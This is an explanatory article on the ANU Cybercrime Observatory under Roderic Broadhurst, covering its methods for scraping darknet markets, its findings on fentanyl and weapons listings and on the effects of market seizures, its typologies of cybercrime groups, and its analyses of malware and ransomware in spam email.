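# Roderic Broadhurst and the ANU Cybercrime Observatory: research on darknet markets, online fraud and policing

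## What was the Observatory, and how did it collect its evidence?

The ANU Cybercrime Observatory was a small research group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, led by the criminologist Roderic Broadhurst. Its members studied online crime using data mainly from darknet markets, which are online shops for mostly illegal goods, and from large collections of spam email.

The group grew out of a 2010 grant from the Australian Research Council. Broadhurst led the grant with Ray Choo, who also worked at the Australian Institute of Criminology. The laboratory took the name ANU Cybercrime Observatory in 2012. Its successor, the Australian Cybercrime Observatory, credits Broadhurst and Peter Grabosky, another ANU criminologist, with founding the laboratory. It says Lennon Chang, Steve Chon, Mamoun Alazab and Khoi-Nguyen Tran helped them.

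The Observatory was based at ANU's School of Regulation and Global Governance (RegNet), which studies how governments and other bodies make rules and get people to follow them, in fields from health and climate to crime. Broadhurst came to cybercrime from other research. ANU lists Chinese triads and reoffending among his interests, and the Australian Institute of Criminology lists his early studies of reoffending among prisoners in Western Australia. The work on reoffending probably carried over most directly, because researchers in both fields have to follow the same people through patchy records, though those studying darknet sellers have much less information.

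Broadhurst died on 18 April 2025 (RegNet, 2025). The Observatory then became a national body headquartered at Adelaide University, with ANU as a founding partner. According to their Adelaide University profiles, the criminologist Russell Brewer is its director and Tim Cubitt is deputy director. Brewer is also a visiting fellow at ANU, according to his RegNet profile.

### How a darknet market works

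To a buyer, a darknet market looks much like any shopping site. The difference lies in how people reach it and how they pay.

They reach it through Tor, free software that hides who is visiting a website and can also hide where the site is hosted. Tor sends traffic through a chain of computers called relays and wraps the message in a layer of encryption for each one. Each relay removes one layer and has the addresses of only the machines immediately before and after it, so no single relay can connect the visitor to the site. The United States Naval Research Laboratory designed the system to protect government communications, and most people who use it today have lawful reasons. Ball and Broadhurst (2023), in *Hidden Platforms for Cybercrime*, an account of the group's fieldwork, cite an estimate that about 6.7% of Tor's users use it for illicit purposes, though the share varies widely between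 countries.

Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, digital money that moves without a bank. The Farmer's Market, a site that sold illegal goods online from around 2006, did not use it. Silk Road, which opened in February 2011, combined anonymous browsing, payment in the cryptocurrency bitcoin and parcel delivery, and it became the model for the modern darknet market. Investigators have since learned to trace bitcoin payments, and Ball and Broadhurst report that bitcoin is no longer the markets' preferred currency.

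A buyer usually opens an account and browses the listings, each advertising one product from one vendor (a seller account). The buyer pays the market, which holds the money in escrow while the vendor posts the goods in packaging meant to get past inspection. When the buyer confirms that the parcel has arrived, the market releases the money to the vendor and keeps a commission, typically 3% to 8%. If nothing arrives, the buyer can open a dispute, and the market's administrators decide who gets the money. The buyer then leaves a rating. Because neither side can go to court, later buyers rely mainly on these ratings to judge a vendor.

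Escrow protects buyers from dishonest vendors, but it doesn't protect anyone from the market's operators, who at any moment hold a great deal of other people's money. In an exit scam, the operators close the site and keep the money.

Markets also differ in size. Ball and Broadhurst count a site as an "omnibus" market if it carries more than 1,000 listings on any given day from at least several vendors. A "niche" market typically has one vendor and a narrow range, and may sell goods that omnibus markets usually ban, such as weapons. Omnibus markets give a quick picture of what is available and at what price.

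### From web page to database

The earliest researchers on these markets copied listings by hand, which limited how much they could collect and how often. In 2012 Nicolas Christin automated the job for Silk Road with an off-the-shelf program for copying websites. He logged in once and had the program reuse that login to get past the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out.

The Observatory built its own tools. Ball and Broadhurst (2019) describe them in *Data Capture and Analysis of Darknet Markets* and concede that the methods "are not error-free". First, a program called a crawler follows every link within a site and saves each page it reaches. This produces a dated, static copy of the market that researchers can browse even if the market has gone. The copy is commonly called a scrape, although the scraper is strictly the second program, which extracts information from the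 saved pages.

Darknet markets are harder to crawl than ordinary websites. Nearly all require an account, newer ones have strong CAPTCHAs, and sessions expire after a set time, so the crawler or its operator has to keep logging back in. Connections over Tor also fail constantly. A crawler that requests pages too quickly can take the site down, which amounts to attacking it. If it crawls slowly, the first pages it saves may be out of date by the time it saves the last, since a full copy can take anywhere from hours to days.

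Ideally, each copy would be complete and instantaneous, and researchers would take copies often, but weekly or monthly collection is more common than daily. Ball and Broadhurst found no clear reason for the intervals that different teams use, beyond time and cost.

The scraper then turns the saved pages into a table with one row per listing. At a minimum, each row holds the product name, the vendor name, their web addresses, the price in bitcoin, and the price in ordinary money at the exchange rate when the crawler saved the page. Some markets also display the quantity sold or the vendor's rating, which the scraper collects where it can. Since every market has its own layout, a scraper written for one may not work on another. A column that is full for one market may be empty for the next, and the analyst has to treat the gap as missing information rather than, for example, zero sales.

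The researchers then clean the data by standardising the text, removing clutter and accounting for duplicates, which arise because many services run several addresses at once. On 16 August 2021 the group's crawler found 25,913 Tor addresses, which belonged to 13,342 distinct services, of which 8,184 were active. Darknet markets made up 5.7% of the active services, or 463 of them. Sites for counterfeit goods, a category that included fake documents and stolen data, made up 31.5%.

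The same problem occurs inside a market. A vendor may advertise one drug at six different weights, then advertise all six again on a second market. A study of how many people sell the drug would count these twelve listings as one offer, while a study of how easily a buyer would come across it might reasonably count them all.

Researchers classify the listings by product type. No complete scheme exists for darknet products, so they either build their own or borrow one. For example, software from a team at the University of New South Wales automatically assigns drug listings to categories in the World Health Organization's classification of medicines. This works for drugs and pharmaceuticals, but not for other products such as forged passports.

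The Observatory's records include each vendor's name and, where there is one, PGP key, which can be used to match vendors across markets. PGP is an encryption system in which a person publishes one key, which anyone can use to send them secret messages, and keeps a second key private to read those messages. Names are weak evidence, because anybody can open an account under a trusted vendor's name on a new market. A shared public key is better evidence, because an impostor who copied it could not read customers' encrypted messages without the private key. Even so, a match cannot show how many people are behind the linked accounts, and a vendor who wants a fresh start can make a new key.

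### Forums, consent and what the researchers avoided

The group also read darknet forums, where buyers and vendors discuss which sellers are reliable, how pure the products are and why a market has gone offline. Forum posts take much longer to analyse than listings. Language-processing software handles slang and abbreviations poorly, and Ball and Broadhurst found that people still had to do much of the coding by hand, reading closely and labelling themes as they emerged. The group used the posts as a rough check on the crawler's numbers, and often first learned of a new market or product from them.

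None of the people in these data agreed to take part in research. Ball and Broadhurst argue that the legal risk to them is minimal, because Tor conceals their identities from researchers as well as from everyone else. They also recommend replacing usernames with pseudonyms and avoiding direct quotations that would lead back to a particular user. Vendors might still be concerned, because the acknowledgements thank a division of the Australian Federal Police.

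Their reasoning about consent is weaker. They treat posts on an open forum like behaviour in a public place, which researchers may observe without asking. But they define an open forum in one passage as one that people can read and post in without registering, and in another as one where "registration and login credentials are required". This may be only a slip, but it matters because most darknet sites require an account, so few would count as public under the first definition. The group stayed out of closed forums, where even reading requires registration, and they say covert observation there would need ethical approval.

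The researchers were fairly open with the market operators. Their crawler identified itself to each site with a line of text, and no administrator ever contacted them. Websites can also publish a file listing pages that crawlers should leave alone, and where a market had no such file, the researchers assumed they could copy everything. Christin had earlier asked whether getting around a CAPTCHA counts as hacking, and nobody seems to have settled the question.

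The more serious danger was to the researchers themselves. In the August 2021 count, 21.9% of working sites hosted unmoderated pornography, a category that included child sexual abuse material. Some sites put such images in the CAPTCHA, so a researcher can see them before even entering the site. Researchers usually program crawlers to skip images where the risk is high, and read the text with any pictures obscured. The Observatory's ethics protocol added psychological debriefing for researchers and a secure procedure for referring what they found to police. Text also carries a legal risk, because possessing written descriptions of child sexual abuse may be an offence in Australia.

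### What the listings can and cannot show

A listing is strong evidence that somebody was advertising a product at a certain price on the day of the scrape, but it does not show that anyone bought the product, or even that the vendor had any to sell.

Some markets publish sales figures, but many do not, so researchers often count reviews instead. These counts can underestimate sales because some satisfied buyers never leave a review, or overestimate them because some vendors and markets fake reviews. Ball and Broadhurst think that fake reviews may be common and admit that they are hard to detect.

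Fraud is a related problem, because a vendor who plans to take the money and send nothing will write the same advertisement as an honest dealer, and the two look identical in a database. The risk is presumably worst on niche sites where the vendor also runs the market, since no third party holds the buyer's payment. An alarming product on such a site may be advertised only to lure buyers into paying. This matters especially for the group's research on weapons.

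There is also no full list of markets to sample from. Europol, the European Union's police agency, identified 103 between 2010 and 2017, and another count added 43 for 2018 to 2020, but neither was complete, and most markets closed within a year. Researchers generally know which markets are most popular at a given time because directory sites list them, but findings about those markets may not hold for the rest. Estimates for Tor as a whole are even less certain. Ball and Broadhurst cite earlier studies in which the share of suspicious or illicit sites ranges from 20% to 57%, depending on which addresses the researchers started with, what they counted as illicit and how they treated sites they could not open.

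Comparisons over time are more promising. If a team scrapes the same market in the same way every week, many of the errors should stay roughly constant, so a change in the mix of products or in asking prices probably reflects something real. However, the Observatory's studies were often short, which limited these comparisons. The Australian National University lists two "policy sprints" from 2019, one on the opioid fentanyl and one on weapons, that each lasted about five months. Sudden drops in listings are also hard to interpret, because vendors may have left, the crawler may have failed halfway through, or a rival may have been flooding the site with traffic to force it offline.

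Telling these apart matters most when a market disappears. The group considered a market closed after two weeks without activity, a cut-off that Ball and Broadhurst call arbitrary. To find the cause, the group went back to the forums, where users were usually already arguing over whether the police had seized the site or the operators had run off with the money.

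## What was for sale on darknet markets, and what happened when police closed them?

Most of the products on large darknet markets are illegal drugs. The Observatory paid particular attention to opioids, which include heroin, morphine and many prescription painkillers. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that can be up to 80 times as powerful as morphine. Carfentanil, a chemical relative designed to sedate elephants, is even stronger. Vendors rely on the post, and an ordinary envelope can hold a great many doses of either drug.

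### Fentanyl

Between 2 January and 27 March 2019, the group scraped several popular markets and counted 127,541 distinct drug listings. According to *Fentanyl availability on darknet markets*, 13,135 of them were for opioids, including 1,118 for fentanyl or its analogues (close chemical relatives). Fentanyl and its analogues made up about 8.5% of opioid listings but less than 1% of all drug listings.

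The 303 vendors behind those listings offered between 27.3 and 39.3 kilograms in total, an average of roughly 90 to 130 grams each, though a few wholesalers may have held most of the stock. At the average asking price for fentanyl, A$99 per gram, the total would have cost between A$2.7 million and A$3.9 million.

In 2019 journalists reported that the stock amounted to billions of doses. A typical medical dose of fentanyl is 50 to 100 micrograms, so 39.3 kilograms would make several hundred million doses at most, and only if the drug was pure and actually existed. Billions of doses would be possible only if much of the stock was pure carfentanil, which works in far smaller amounts. But vendors were asking A$26.8 per gram for carfentanil, about a quarter of the price of fentanyl, the weaker drug. That low price makes more sense if they were selling carfentanil heavily diluted or had none to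 send.

### Weapons and COVID-19 products

The group searched eight omnibus markets and 12 niche ones for weapons between 8 July and 16 December 2019. In *Illicit firearms and other weapons on darknet markets*, Broadhurst, Foye and colleagues (2021) counted 2,124 weapons-related listings among 1,099,257 unique listings, or about 0.19%. Of these, 1,790 were for firearms (1,497 handguns, 218 rifles, 41 submachine guns and 34 shotguns). The total also includes 79 listings for ammunition, 24 for accessories such as silencers, and 112 for digital products, mostly do-it-yourself manuals.

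Researchers had to do much of the counting by eye because a search for gun names also brings up a lot of drugs. "AK-47" is a common name for cannabis, "Glock" is a brand of cannabis seeds, and "Grenade" is a kind of ecstasy pill. Some vendors also misspelled their products, perhaps to get past markets that discouraged weapons. Empire removed firearm listings, while Agartha and Berlusconi apparently banned them but left them up.

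Guns do not seem to have become a larger share of listings. An earlier team found 339 firearms among 167,693 listings on 12 omnibus markets in September 2016, or 0.2%. The Observatory's figure for 2019 works out at 0.16%, although the two teams chose different markets and counted over different lengths of time.

The Observatory's researchers did not buy guns to check whether they would arrive. Broadhurst and colleagues suspected that one market, Dark Shades, was a scam or a police trap, because its products and prices never changed. But some of the trade was real. Four men in the US state of Georgia pleaded guilty to smuggling guns by post inside electronic equipment. Their syndicate, which sold on a darknet market, had sent out more than 70 guns and charged US$3,400 for a Glock pistol that usually sold for US$500. The case does not show how many of the 1,790 listings were genuine.

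The group did a much quicker survey at the start of the pandemic, checking 20 markets on 3 April 2020. It found 645 listings for COVID-19 products on 12 of them, or 222 after removing duplicates. Nearly half of the 222 were for protective equipment such as masks. Some vendors were already advertising vaccines, months before any regulator approved one.

### The closures of 2019

Darknet markets close often, usually without police involvement. The European Union's drug-monitoring agency examined 89 markets that operated between 2010 and June 2017. Exit scams were the main reported reason for closure (UNSW 2022), and voluntary shutdowns were another major one.

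In 2019 the group observed all of these within a year. It scraped darknet markets 251 times over 352 days, roughly once every weekday, starting with eight markets and adding four more as others closed. Broadhurst and four co-authors published the results in *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability* (2021).

To judge what a closure did, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without it. A time-series model makes one from the earlier data. It fits the trend in the counts up to the closure, along with any regular rhythm such as quiet Sundays, and projects both forward. The researchers then compare the projection with what they actually counted. In its simplest form the model is:

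listings on day *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (1 after the closure, 0 before) + *d* × (days since the closure) + error

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the normal daily growth. The closure's effect is captured by *c*, the immediate jump or drop, and *d*, the change in growth afterwards. Suppose opioid listings stood at 10,000 on the day of a closure and had been growing by 50 a day. At that rate, there would be 11,000 listings 20 days later. If the researchers counted 9,500, the shortfall would be 1,500, even though the number had fallen by only 500. The model also has to account for each day's count closely resembling the last, because vendors leave listings up for weeks. Otherwise researchers could mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the closure.

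According to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research reveals the impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, the operators of Dream closed it voluntarily, its vendors moved to both new and established markets, and total opioid listings rose. Perhaps listings rose because vendors who had lost one shop opened several and advertised the same stock in each. However, 74% of the more than 4,100 opioid vendors the group identified that year used only one market, according to The Area News.

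Police then seized Wall Street, which had carried most of the fentanyl listings, and its vendors moved elsewhere too. They also seized the smaller market Valhalla, and in July the operators of Nightmare ran off with their users' money. Berlusconi had grown considerably as its rivals disappeared and had more than a third of the opioid listings. Italian police seized it on 28 September and arrested its three administrators. This time, total opioid listings fell significantly.

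Prices also rose, with the median for opioids peaking at $429 per gram. Some vendors may have raised their prices because supply was short or the risk was greater. But the median would also rise if the cheapest vendors left and the rest didn't raise theirs.

The researchers also found that some vendors replaced fentanyl with other opioids or other drugs. Broadhurst compared a crackdown to a searchlight, and told CityNews that markets hoping to stay open would often ban products likely to attract it. If vendors switched to less dangerous drugs, a seizure could save lives without reducing the total number of listings. A ban might also lead vendors to sell fentanyl under another name, as the misspelled gun listings suggest, and a scraper would record that as a fall in supply.

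### Did the seizures cause the fall?

Rick Brown, the institute's deputy director, said that the results reinforced the importance of "sustained efforts" by police. He argues that one seizure only moves vendors to other markets, whereas several in a row weaken the trade. He may be right, but Berlusconi was the largest opioid market in the study, so closing it might have had the same effect if police had done it first. One sequence of closures isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

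The closures also happened close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Samsara began an orderly closure on 8 November and Tochka's operators carried out an exit scam on 28 November, both within nine weeks of the Berlusconi seizure. The study ended on 20 December, so these two closures may have caused some of the fall that followed the seizure. The effect of the Wall Street seizure is also hard to isolate. DarkOwl's *Darknet Whack-A-Mole* describes how the market's operators were already carrying out an exit scam, and how one of its moderators was blackmailing users and then published login details for the site, so vendors had good reasons to leave before any police announcement. On 1 May, two days before Europol announced the seizure, China also placed all fentanyl-related substances under legal control, which may have cut supply at the source.

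A comparison group would have helped, and Ladegaard's *Crime displacement in digital drug markets* (2019) shows why. He followed sales of MDMA (ecstasy) on a market called Agora after Dutch police arrested a leading vendor on 16 December 2014. Dutch MDMA sales dropped below his model's forecast, as they would if the arrest had worked, but sales of all other drugs, from all countries, dropped at the same time, most likely because it was Christmas. After the holidays the other sales recovered and Dutch MDMA sales stayed low, so he concluded that the arrest had been moderately successful. Even this is doubtful, because the model's estimate of the change is −0.02 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.1, which is indistinguishable from no change.

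Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues made this kind of comparison for opioids in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, which covered 31 markets around the time the United States tightened its rules on a common painkiller in 2014. They tracked prescription sedatives, steroids and stimulants alongside prescription opioids, and compared American vendors with those elsewhere. A general shift in the darknet trade would have affected the other products too. The method would be harder to apply to a market seizure, which removes every product at once, but researchers could still have used it to check whether opioids fell by more than cannabis.

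Broadhurst and his colleagues were more careful than the institute. Their abstract describes most of the effects as short-lived, and Broadhurst told Canberra Daily that policing the markets was a game of whack-a-mole, in which closed markets reappear in a new shape. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission simplified the finding further in its *Submission to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Law Enforcement* (2022), which cites the study as showing that opioid availability fell only after four successive "take downs", the first three of which had no impact. Police seized only three of the markets in the study. Dream, the first to close, shut voluntarily.

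### Where the vendors go

Ladegaard's work on larger police operations better shows how long the effects last. In November 2014 police in the United States and 16 European countries closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets. The number of open markets fell from 19 to 12, but had risen to 22 a little over six months later. Of the 672 vendors active on Silk Road 2 just before it closed, 298 sold on a rival market, Evolution, and 357 on Agora. Together they earned nearly $40 million on the two sites over the following months.

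An earlier study of the same operation, by David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, found far less movement. Twelve weeks later, about 8% of vendors from the closed markets had registered on new ones. Ladegaard suggests that the difference comes from the choice of markets and from patchier data in the earlier study. A simpler reason may also be that the earlier figure counts new registrations, while Ladegaard's figures appear to include vendors who already had a second shop open when police closed the first. Those vendors hadn't moved, but they had clearly kept selling.

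Both studies concluded that crackdowns have little long-term effect. SciTechDaily (2019) reports that Jacob Miller of Southern Utah University similarly found no lasting effect from American enforcement when he studied darknet opioid purchases from 2014 to 2016.

One case in Ladegaard's own figures doesn't fit this view well. In July 2017 American and Dutch police took down AlphaBay and Hansa, two of the largest markets. The number of open markets fell from 26 to 17 and was still 17 nearly 11 months later. Dutch police had secretly been running Hansa for almost a month, collecting information on vendors and buyers who arrived from AlphaBay. This may have done more damage than an ordinary seizure, because afterwards nobody could be sure who was running the market they had fled to. But this too is a single case, and the number of markets doesn't show how much they sold.

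### Should police close every market?

Some researchers argue that closing markets indiscriminately can do harm. Buyers on a darknet market can read reviews and warn one another about bad batches, and some have taken advice from drug-checking services on the forums. They lose much of this when a market closes, and some may go back to buying on the street. Zambiasi's *Drugs on the Web, Crime in the Streets* compared daily US crime figures just before and after unexpected market shutdowns. It found that street drug crime rose by 5% to almost 10%, then returned to normal within ten days.

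The usual alternative is to target the most dangerous products first. While Dutch police were running Hansa, they banned fentanyl but let other drug sales continue, reasoning that those sales would otherwise have happened elsewhere. Ladegaard proposes that police announce they will target the markets selling the most harmful goods first. Vendors who are moving anyway would then have a reason to choose a market that bans fentanyl.

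Users might not cooperate, since hundreds of vendors moved from Silk Road 2 to Evolution even though it sold guns, stolen card data and fentanyl. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission also cites two cases that give reason to doubt that the markets protect buyers much: a supplier offered a regular fentanyl importer a free trial of carfentanil, and a product sold as heroin contained fentanyl, carfentanil and sedatives.

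On balance, the Observatory's findings support selective policing more than closing every market. The fall in total opioid listings depends on one seizure at the end of a messy year. The shift away from fentanyl appears in the study as an effect of market closures in general, and it fits with what market operators were doing themselves. The evidence for this shift would be stronger if someone had tested what buyers received in the post.

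### How large are the markets now?

The National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre at the University of New South Wales has counted drug listings since 2014. *Trends in the availability and types of drugs sold on the internet*, by Man, Sutherland and colleagues, covers the year to May 2025. The earlier figures below come from the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's submission and two of the centre's bulletins (2023).

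| Month | Drug listings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | 11,308 | Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission |
| January 2020 | 41,880 | Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission |
| June 2022 | 58,315 | National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre |
| October 2022 | 77,090 | National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre |
| May 2023 | 47,042 | National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre |
| September 2023 | 38,698 | National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre |
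| June 2024 | 22,839 | Man and colleagues |
| May 2025 | 39,554 | Man and colleagues |

The count for May 2025 is close to the one for January 2020 and about half the highest figure in the table. Individual markets are short-lived. None of the four largest markets in September 2023 was among the 15 that the centre monitored from June 2024. One of the four, Incognito, shut down in March 2024, and its owner later pleaded guilty to drug and money-laundering charges, according to the Department of Justice.

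The table's growth rate for the last year, 5.1% a month, is probably too high. Listings rose by 16,715 in total, but three markets added to the count in March 2025 had 10,871 between them at their largest, and at least one of those markets may already have been open for more than a year. On the other hand, the trend figures leave out the second-largest market, Abacus, which had 10,640 listings at its peak, because its CAPTCHAs took too much labour to solve regularly.

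Police action against opioids in late 2019 did not permanently remove them from the markets. Excluding heroin, opioids made up 7.5% of listings in the year to May 2025. Drug Science describes a study of 13 markets in which the opioid share rose from 5.5% in 2012–2019 to 9.25% in 2022–2023. But the Observatory had already measured 10.3% in early 2019, so the rise may come partly from differences in what the researchers counted.

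Most drug users don't buy from darknet markets. In a 2021 survey of Australians who regularly took ecstasy and other stimulants, 7% had obtained drugs through the darknet in the past year, while 71% had arranged a purchase through social networking apps. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission considers large shipments by sea and air a far greater threat than darknet sales, except for drugs like fentanyl that can kill in tiny amounts.

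The two largest markets in the 2025 count, Archetyp and Abacus, have since closed. European police seized Archetyp in June 2025, and Abacus went offline a few weeks later in what looked like an exit scam.

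## Who commits cybercrime, and with what tools?

A darknet listing names a vendor's account but doesn't show who runs it or whether they work alone, so the Observatory's researchers used public cases to study offenders. Broadhurst, Grabosky and colleagues described 16 of these cases in *Organizations and Cyber crime* (2014), covering six individuals, eight groups and two operations attributed to governments. They used the cases to try out a classification of cybercrime groups that the criminologist Michael McGuire had published in 2012.

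### Six kinds of group

McGuire sorts groups by whether they work mostly online, mostly offline or both, then divides each category into two types by how closely members are tied together.

| Where the group works | Type | How it is organised | Typical activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly online | Swarm | Common purpose, little or no leadership | Political protest, hate crime |
| Mostly online | Hub | A core of organisers with associates around it | Piracy, phishing, illicit markets |
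| Online and offline | Clustered hybrid | A small group focused on one activity or method | Copying bank cards, then using or selling the data |
| Online and offline | Extended hybrid | Many associates and subgroups, with some coordination | A mixture of crimes |
| Mostly offline | Hierarchy | A traditional criminal group, such as a crime family | Online gambling, pornography, extortion |
| Mostly offline | Aggregate | Loose and temporary, often without a clear purpose | Coordinating a riot by phone |

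Among the online groups, LulzSec falls between a swarm and a hub. It was small and had an alleged leader, who later became an FBI informant, but it reportedly worked with Anonymous, a much larger and looser collective. LulzSec members broke into Sony Pictures' computer systems and published thousands of customers' personal details, apparently to show that the company's security was poor. DNSChanger is a clearer example of a hub. Six Estonian men posing as a legitimate company infected about four million computers with malware that replaced the advertisements on websites with ones they had sold. They allegedly made $14 million.

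In the "Unlimited Operation" of 2012 and 2013, hackers broke into the networks of financial institutions, stole the details of prepaid debit cards and removed the withdrawal limits. Crews in many countries put the details on fake cards and used them at cash machines. In just over ten hours in February 2013, they withdrew more than US$40 million worldwide, including US$2.4 million from around 3,000 machines in New York. Two members of the New York crew were bus drivers. Broadhurst and his co-authors call this the work of a hierarchy, but McGuire's hierarchies operate mainly offline. His hybrid category seems the better fit, because the operation needed people both online and on the street.

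None of the 16 cases involves a crime family moving online. The paper's example of that type is a 2003 New York prosecution in which a soldier of the Gambino family was among those indicted over bogus "free tours" of pornography websites. Prosecutors put the cost to consumers at $230 million.

The authors conclude that McGuire's typology appears reliable, but they didn't test it rigorously. DarkMarket, a site where more than 2,500 members traded stolen card details, had up to four administrators who ran an escrow service and patrolled for banned goods. The authors compare it to a swarm, even though swarms are supposed to have no leaders, and a few sentences later they write that illicit markets resemble hubs. If a case can go into whichever type seems closest, or into two at once, it is hard to see what kind of group would contradict the typology. McGuire himself called it a "best guess"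 and expected it to change.

A second classification in the paper comes from Steven Chabinsky of the FBI, who listed ten roles in a large online fraud. They include programmers who write the malware, hackers who break in, "money mules" who pass on the proceeds, and executives who choose the targets. The list fits groups that are after money. DrinkOrDie, a piracy group that released Windows 95 two weeks before Microsoft did, filled at least six of the ten roles but had no use for money mules because its members were competing for prestige.

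### Is it organised crime?

McGuire estimated that up to 80% of cybercrime could result from some form of organised activity. This can mean a few people cooperating for a few months. Half the groups in McGuire's sample had six or more members, and a quarter had operated for less than six months. The trade publication StrategicRISK simplified the estimate in *Research shows cyber crime stems from six types of organised groups*, reporting that eight out of ten cybercrimes "are committed by organised criminal gangs".

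Broadhurst and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether organised crime groups dominated cybercrime. They thought skilled technicians were responsible for most organised cybercrime, while some traditional crime groups had begun to use digital tools. They expected the distinction between the two to fade.

They acknowledge that their cases can't settle the matter because they did not choose them at random. Police had identified or arrested people in nearly all of the non-government cases. For three of these cases, they drew on a news article about the most notorious cybercriminals of 2011 and how they got caught. People who seek publicity are more likely to end up on such a list than people who quietly steal. This may be why only one of the six individuals, Edward Pearson, seems to have had a financial motive. He stole eight million identities but made only about $3,700, which he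 spent on takeaway meals and phone bills.

The same bias could hide traditional organised crime. A crime family that hires a programmer and avoids direct involvement might never appear in the case against the programmer. So the lack of mafia cases is only weak evidence that mafias weren't involved.

Later Dutch research had better information on each case. According to Electronics360, the researchers reviewed 18 phishing prosecutions using evidence from wiretaps, undercover work and house searches, and their findings contradicted the image of large, sophisticated networks. But these, too, were offenders whom police had caught, and sophisticated ones may be harder to catch.

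The Observatory's researchers also argued that the study of organised crime should include crimes by governments. Their two examples were the Chinese army's alleged theft of trade secrets from foreign companies and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, reportedly by the United States and Israel. They criticised the United Nations for overlooking crimes by states and pointed out that its definition of an organised criminal group requires at least three people, whereas one person can control a botnet (a network of infected computers) with more than a million machines.

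### What came attached to spam

Botnets send most of the world's spam, and spam is one of the main ways of spreading malware. The Australian Communications and Media Authority, which enforces the country's spam law, gave the Observatory access to its Spam Intelligence Database.

In *Spam and criminal activity*, Alazab and Broadhurst analysed about 13.5 million spam emails from 2012. Australian internet providers had reported 13.1 million of them, another 317,109 came from decoy systems set up to attract spam, and 1,369 came from people who had marked them as spam. In *Malware in spam email*, Broadhurst and Trivedi (2020) repeated the analysis with emails from January to September 2016. They checked all the attachments but only a 10% sample of the emails for harmful links, because checking everything would have taken too long.

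| | 2012 | January–September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails collected | 13.45 million | 25.77 million |
| Emails with an attachment | 3.7% | 0.54% |
| Attachments that were harmful | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| Links that were harmful | 22.3% | 10.8% |

Attachments became more dangerous but much rarer. On these figures, about 0.8% of all spam carried a harmful attachment in 2012 and 0.2% in 2016. The real fall was probably smaller, because the 2016 figure excludes repeated copies of the same file, which made up more than half of the attachments. Including these copies would raise the 2016 figure to perhaps 0.5%.

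Both teams used VirusTotal, a service that runs files and links through dozens of antivirus scanners. For the 2012 emails, an item counted as harmful if even one of more than 40 scanners flagged it, so the totals probably include some false alarms. The drop in harmful links is also uncertain, because the Observatory did not receive the 2016 emails until late 2017, and by then the owners of some hacked websites may have cleaned them up. Broadhurst and Trivedi's figure of 10.8% allows for links that no longer worked, but not for cleaned-up sites.

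According to Alazab and Broadhurst, the emails counted in the 2012 figures had all got past existing filters, so the mix depends on what the filters stopped as well as on what criminals sent. The figures also don't show whether anyone opened the messages or lost money.

### How the emails deceived people

The deception usually began with an ordinary message, such as an email about an undelivered parcel or a suspended bank account that asked the recipient to open a file or follow a link. File names often included the names of delivery companies such as FedEx and DHL. In 2016 the most common file names suggested photographs, followed by tickets and invoices.

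The senders also had to get past mail filters, most of which block programs sent as attachments but are less reliable at checking inside compressed files, so most of the malicious attachments in 2012 were zip files. Senders disguised programs as documents with misleading names and icons. They hid the destinations of links with URL shorteners, which turn a long web address into a short one. Twitter's shortener accounted for 56% of the shortened links in 2012, and Bitly's for 36% in 2016.

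Alazab and Broadhurst thought that much of this was spear phishing because 69% of the email attacks went to a single recipient, but a botnet can also send the same message to a million people one at a time. Alazab and Broadhurst describe spammers doing roughly this, using a template and changing a tracking number or a file name. They also found that 40% of the data consisted of emails sent more than 50 times. To identify spear phishing, they would have needed to know whether the content suited the recipient, but the regulator had removed the recipients' identities.

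Their main technical proposal was to train software to recognise harmful emails from their content, without waiting for somebody to blacklist each new threat. They also wanted public education about current tricks, and closer cooperation between police, internet providers and security companies. They had some evidence that cooperation helps. Microsoft, the security company FireEye, American police and the University of Washington worked together against two large botnets, and spam volumes fell from 89 billion emails in July 2010 to 25 billion in June 2011. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but closing the second botnet alone reportedly cut global spam by about 30%.

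### Ransomware

The Observatory published little on ransomware. The *Roderic Broadhurst* page on APO, an online library of policy research, lists five of his reports, none of them mainly about ransomware. The most substantial evidence is in Broadhurst and Trivedi's spam study, where ransomware is one of the things that arrived by email.

They found 118,080 attachments, counting repeats, that carried the four main types of malware. About 72% carried Nemucod, which downloads other malware, typically the ransomware Locky. Another 24% carried Locky itself, which encrypts the victim's files and demands payment, usually in bitcoin. Cerber, a rival to Locky, made up only 1%, and nearly all of it arrived in April. Cerber checks where a computer is and stays dormant in Russia and nearby countries, presumably because its makers wanted to avoid trouble with the local police.

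These figures may understate the year's total because a hardware failure at the Observatory destroyed the emails from October to December 2016, when Nemucod campaigns were especially heavy. The group couldn't get the emails again because the regulator had already archived the originals.

Spam data do not show how ransomware groups divide the work or the money. More recent research looks at ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers supply malware to others who carry out the attacks. *Vendor Communication Themes in Darknet Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Advertisements* examines how vendors on darknet markets promote the service as a ready-made, user-friendly product.

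McGuire's typology fits only part of this business. If the makers recruit regular partners and take a share of each ransom, they look like a hub. If a stranger buys the program and never speaks to them again, the typology doesn't apply, because the seller and customer aren't a group. Advertisements can't show which arrangement is more common.

The Observatory had described an early example of this in the 2014 paper. From 2009, a small group kept Carberp, malware for stealing from bank accounts, for its own use. In 2011 the group began selling it to a few customers. Russian police arrested eight of its operators in March 2012. By December, people connected with Carberp were offering a new version for rent at US$40,000 a month.

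### How much can a criminal buy?

Few beginners could have afforded it at that price, but other tools were cheaper, and Alazab and Broadhurst wrote that ready-made kits allowed "even a novice" to launch a spam attack. The Observatory studied this trade for the Korean Institute of Criminology. *Malware Trends on 'Darknet' Crypto-markets* (Broadhurst, Lord and colleagues, 2018) describes the malware on sale and its prices, using data collected over several months from Dream Market, then one of the largest darknet markets. Broadhurst and Trivedi later cited this study as evidence that malware and fraud services were widely available.

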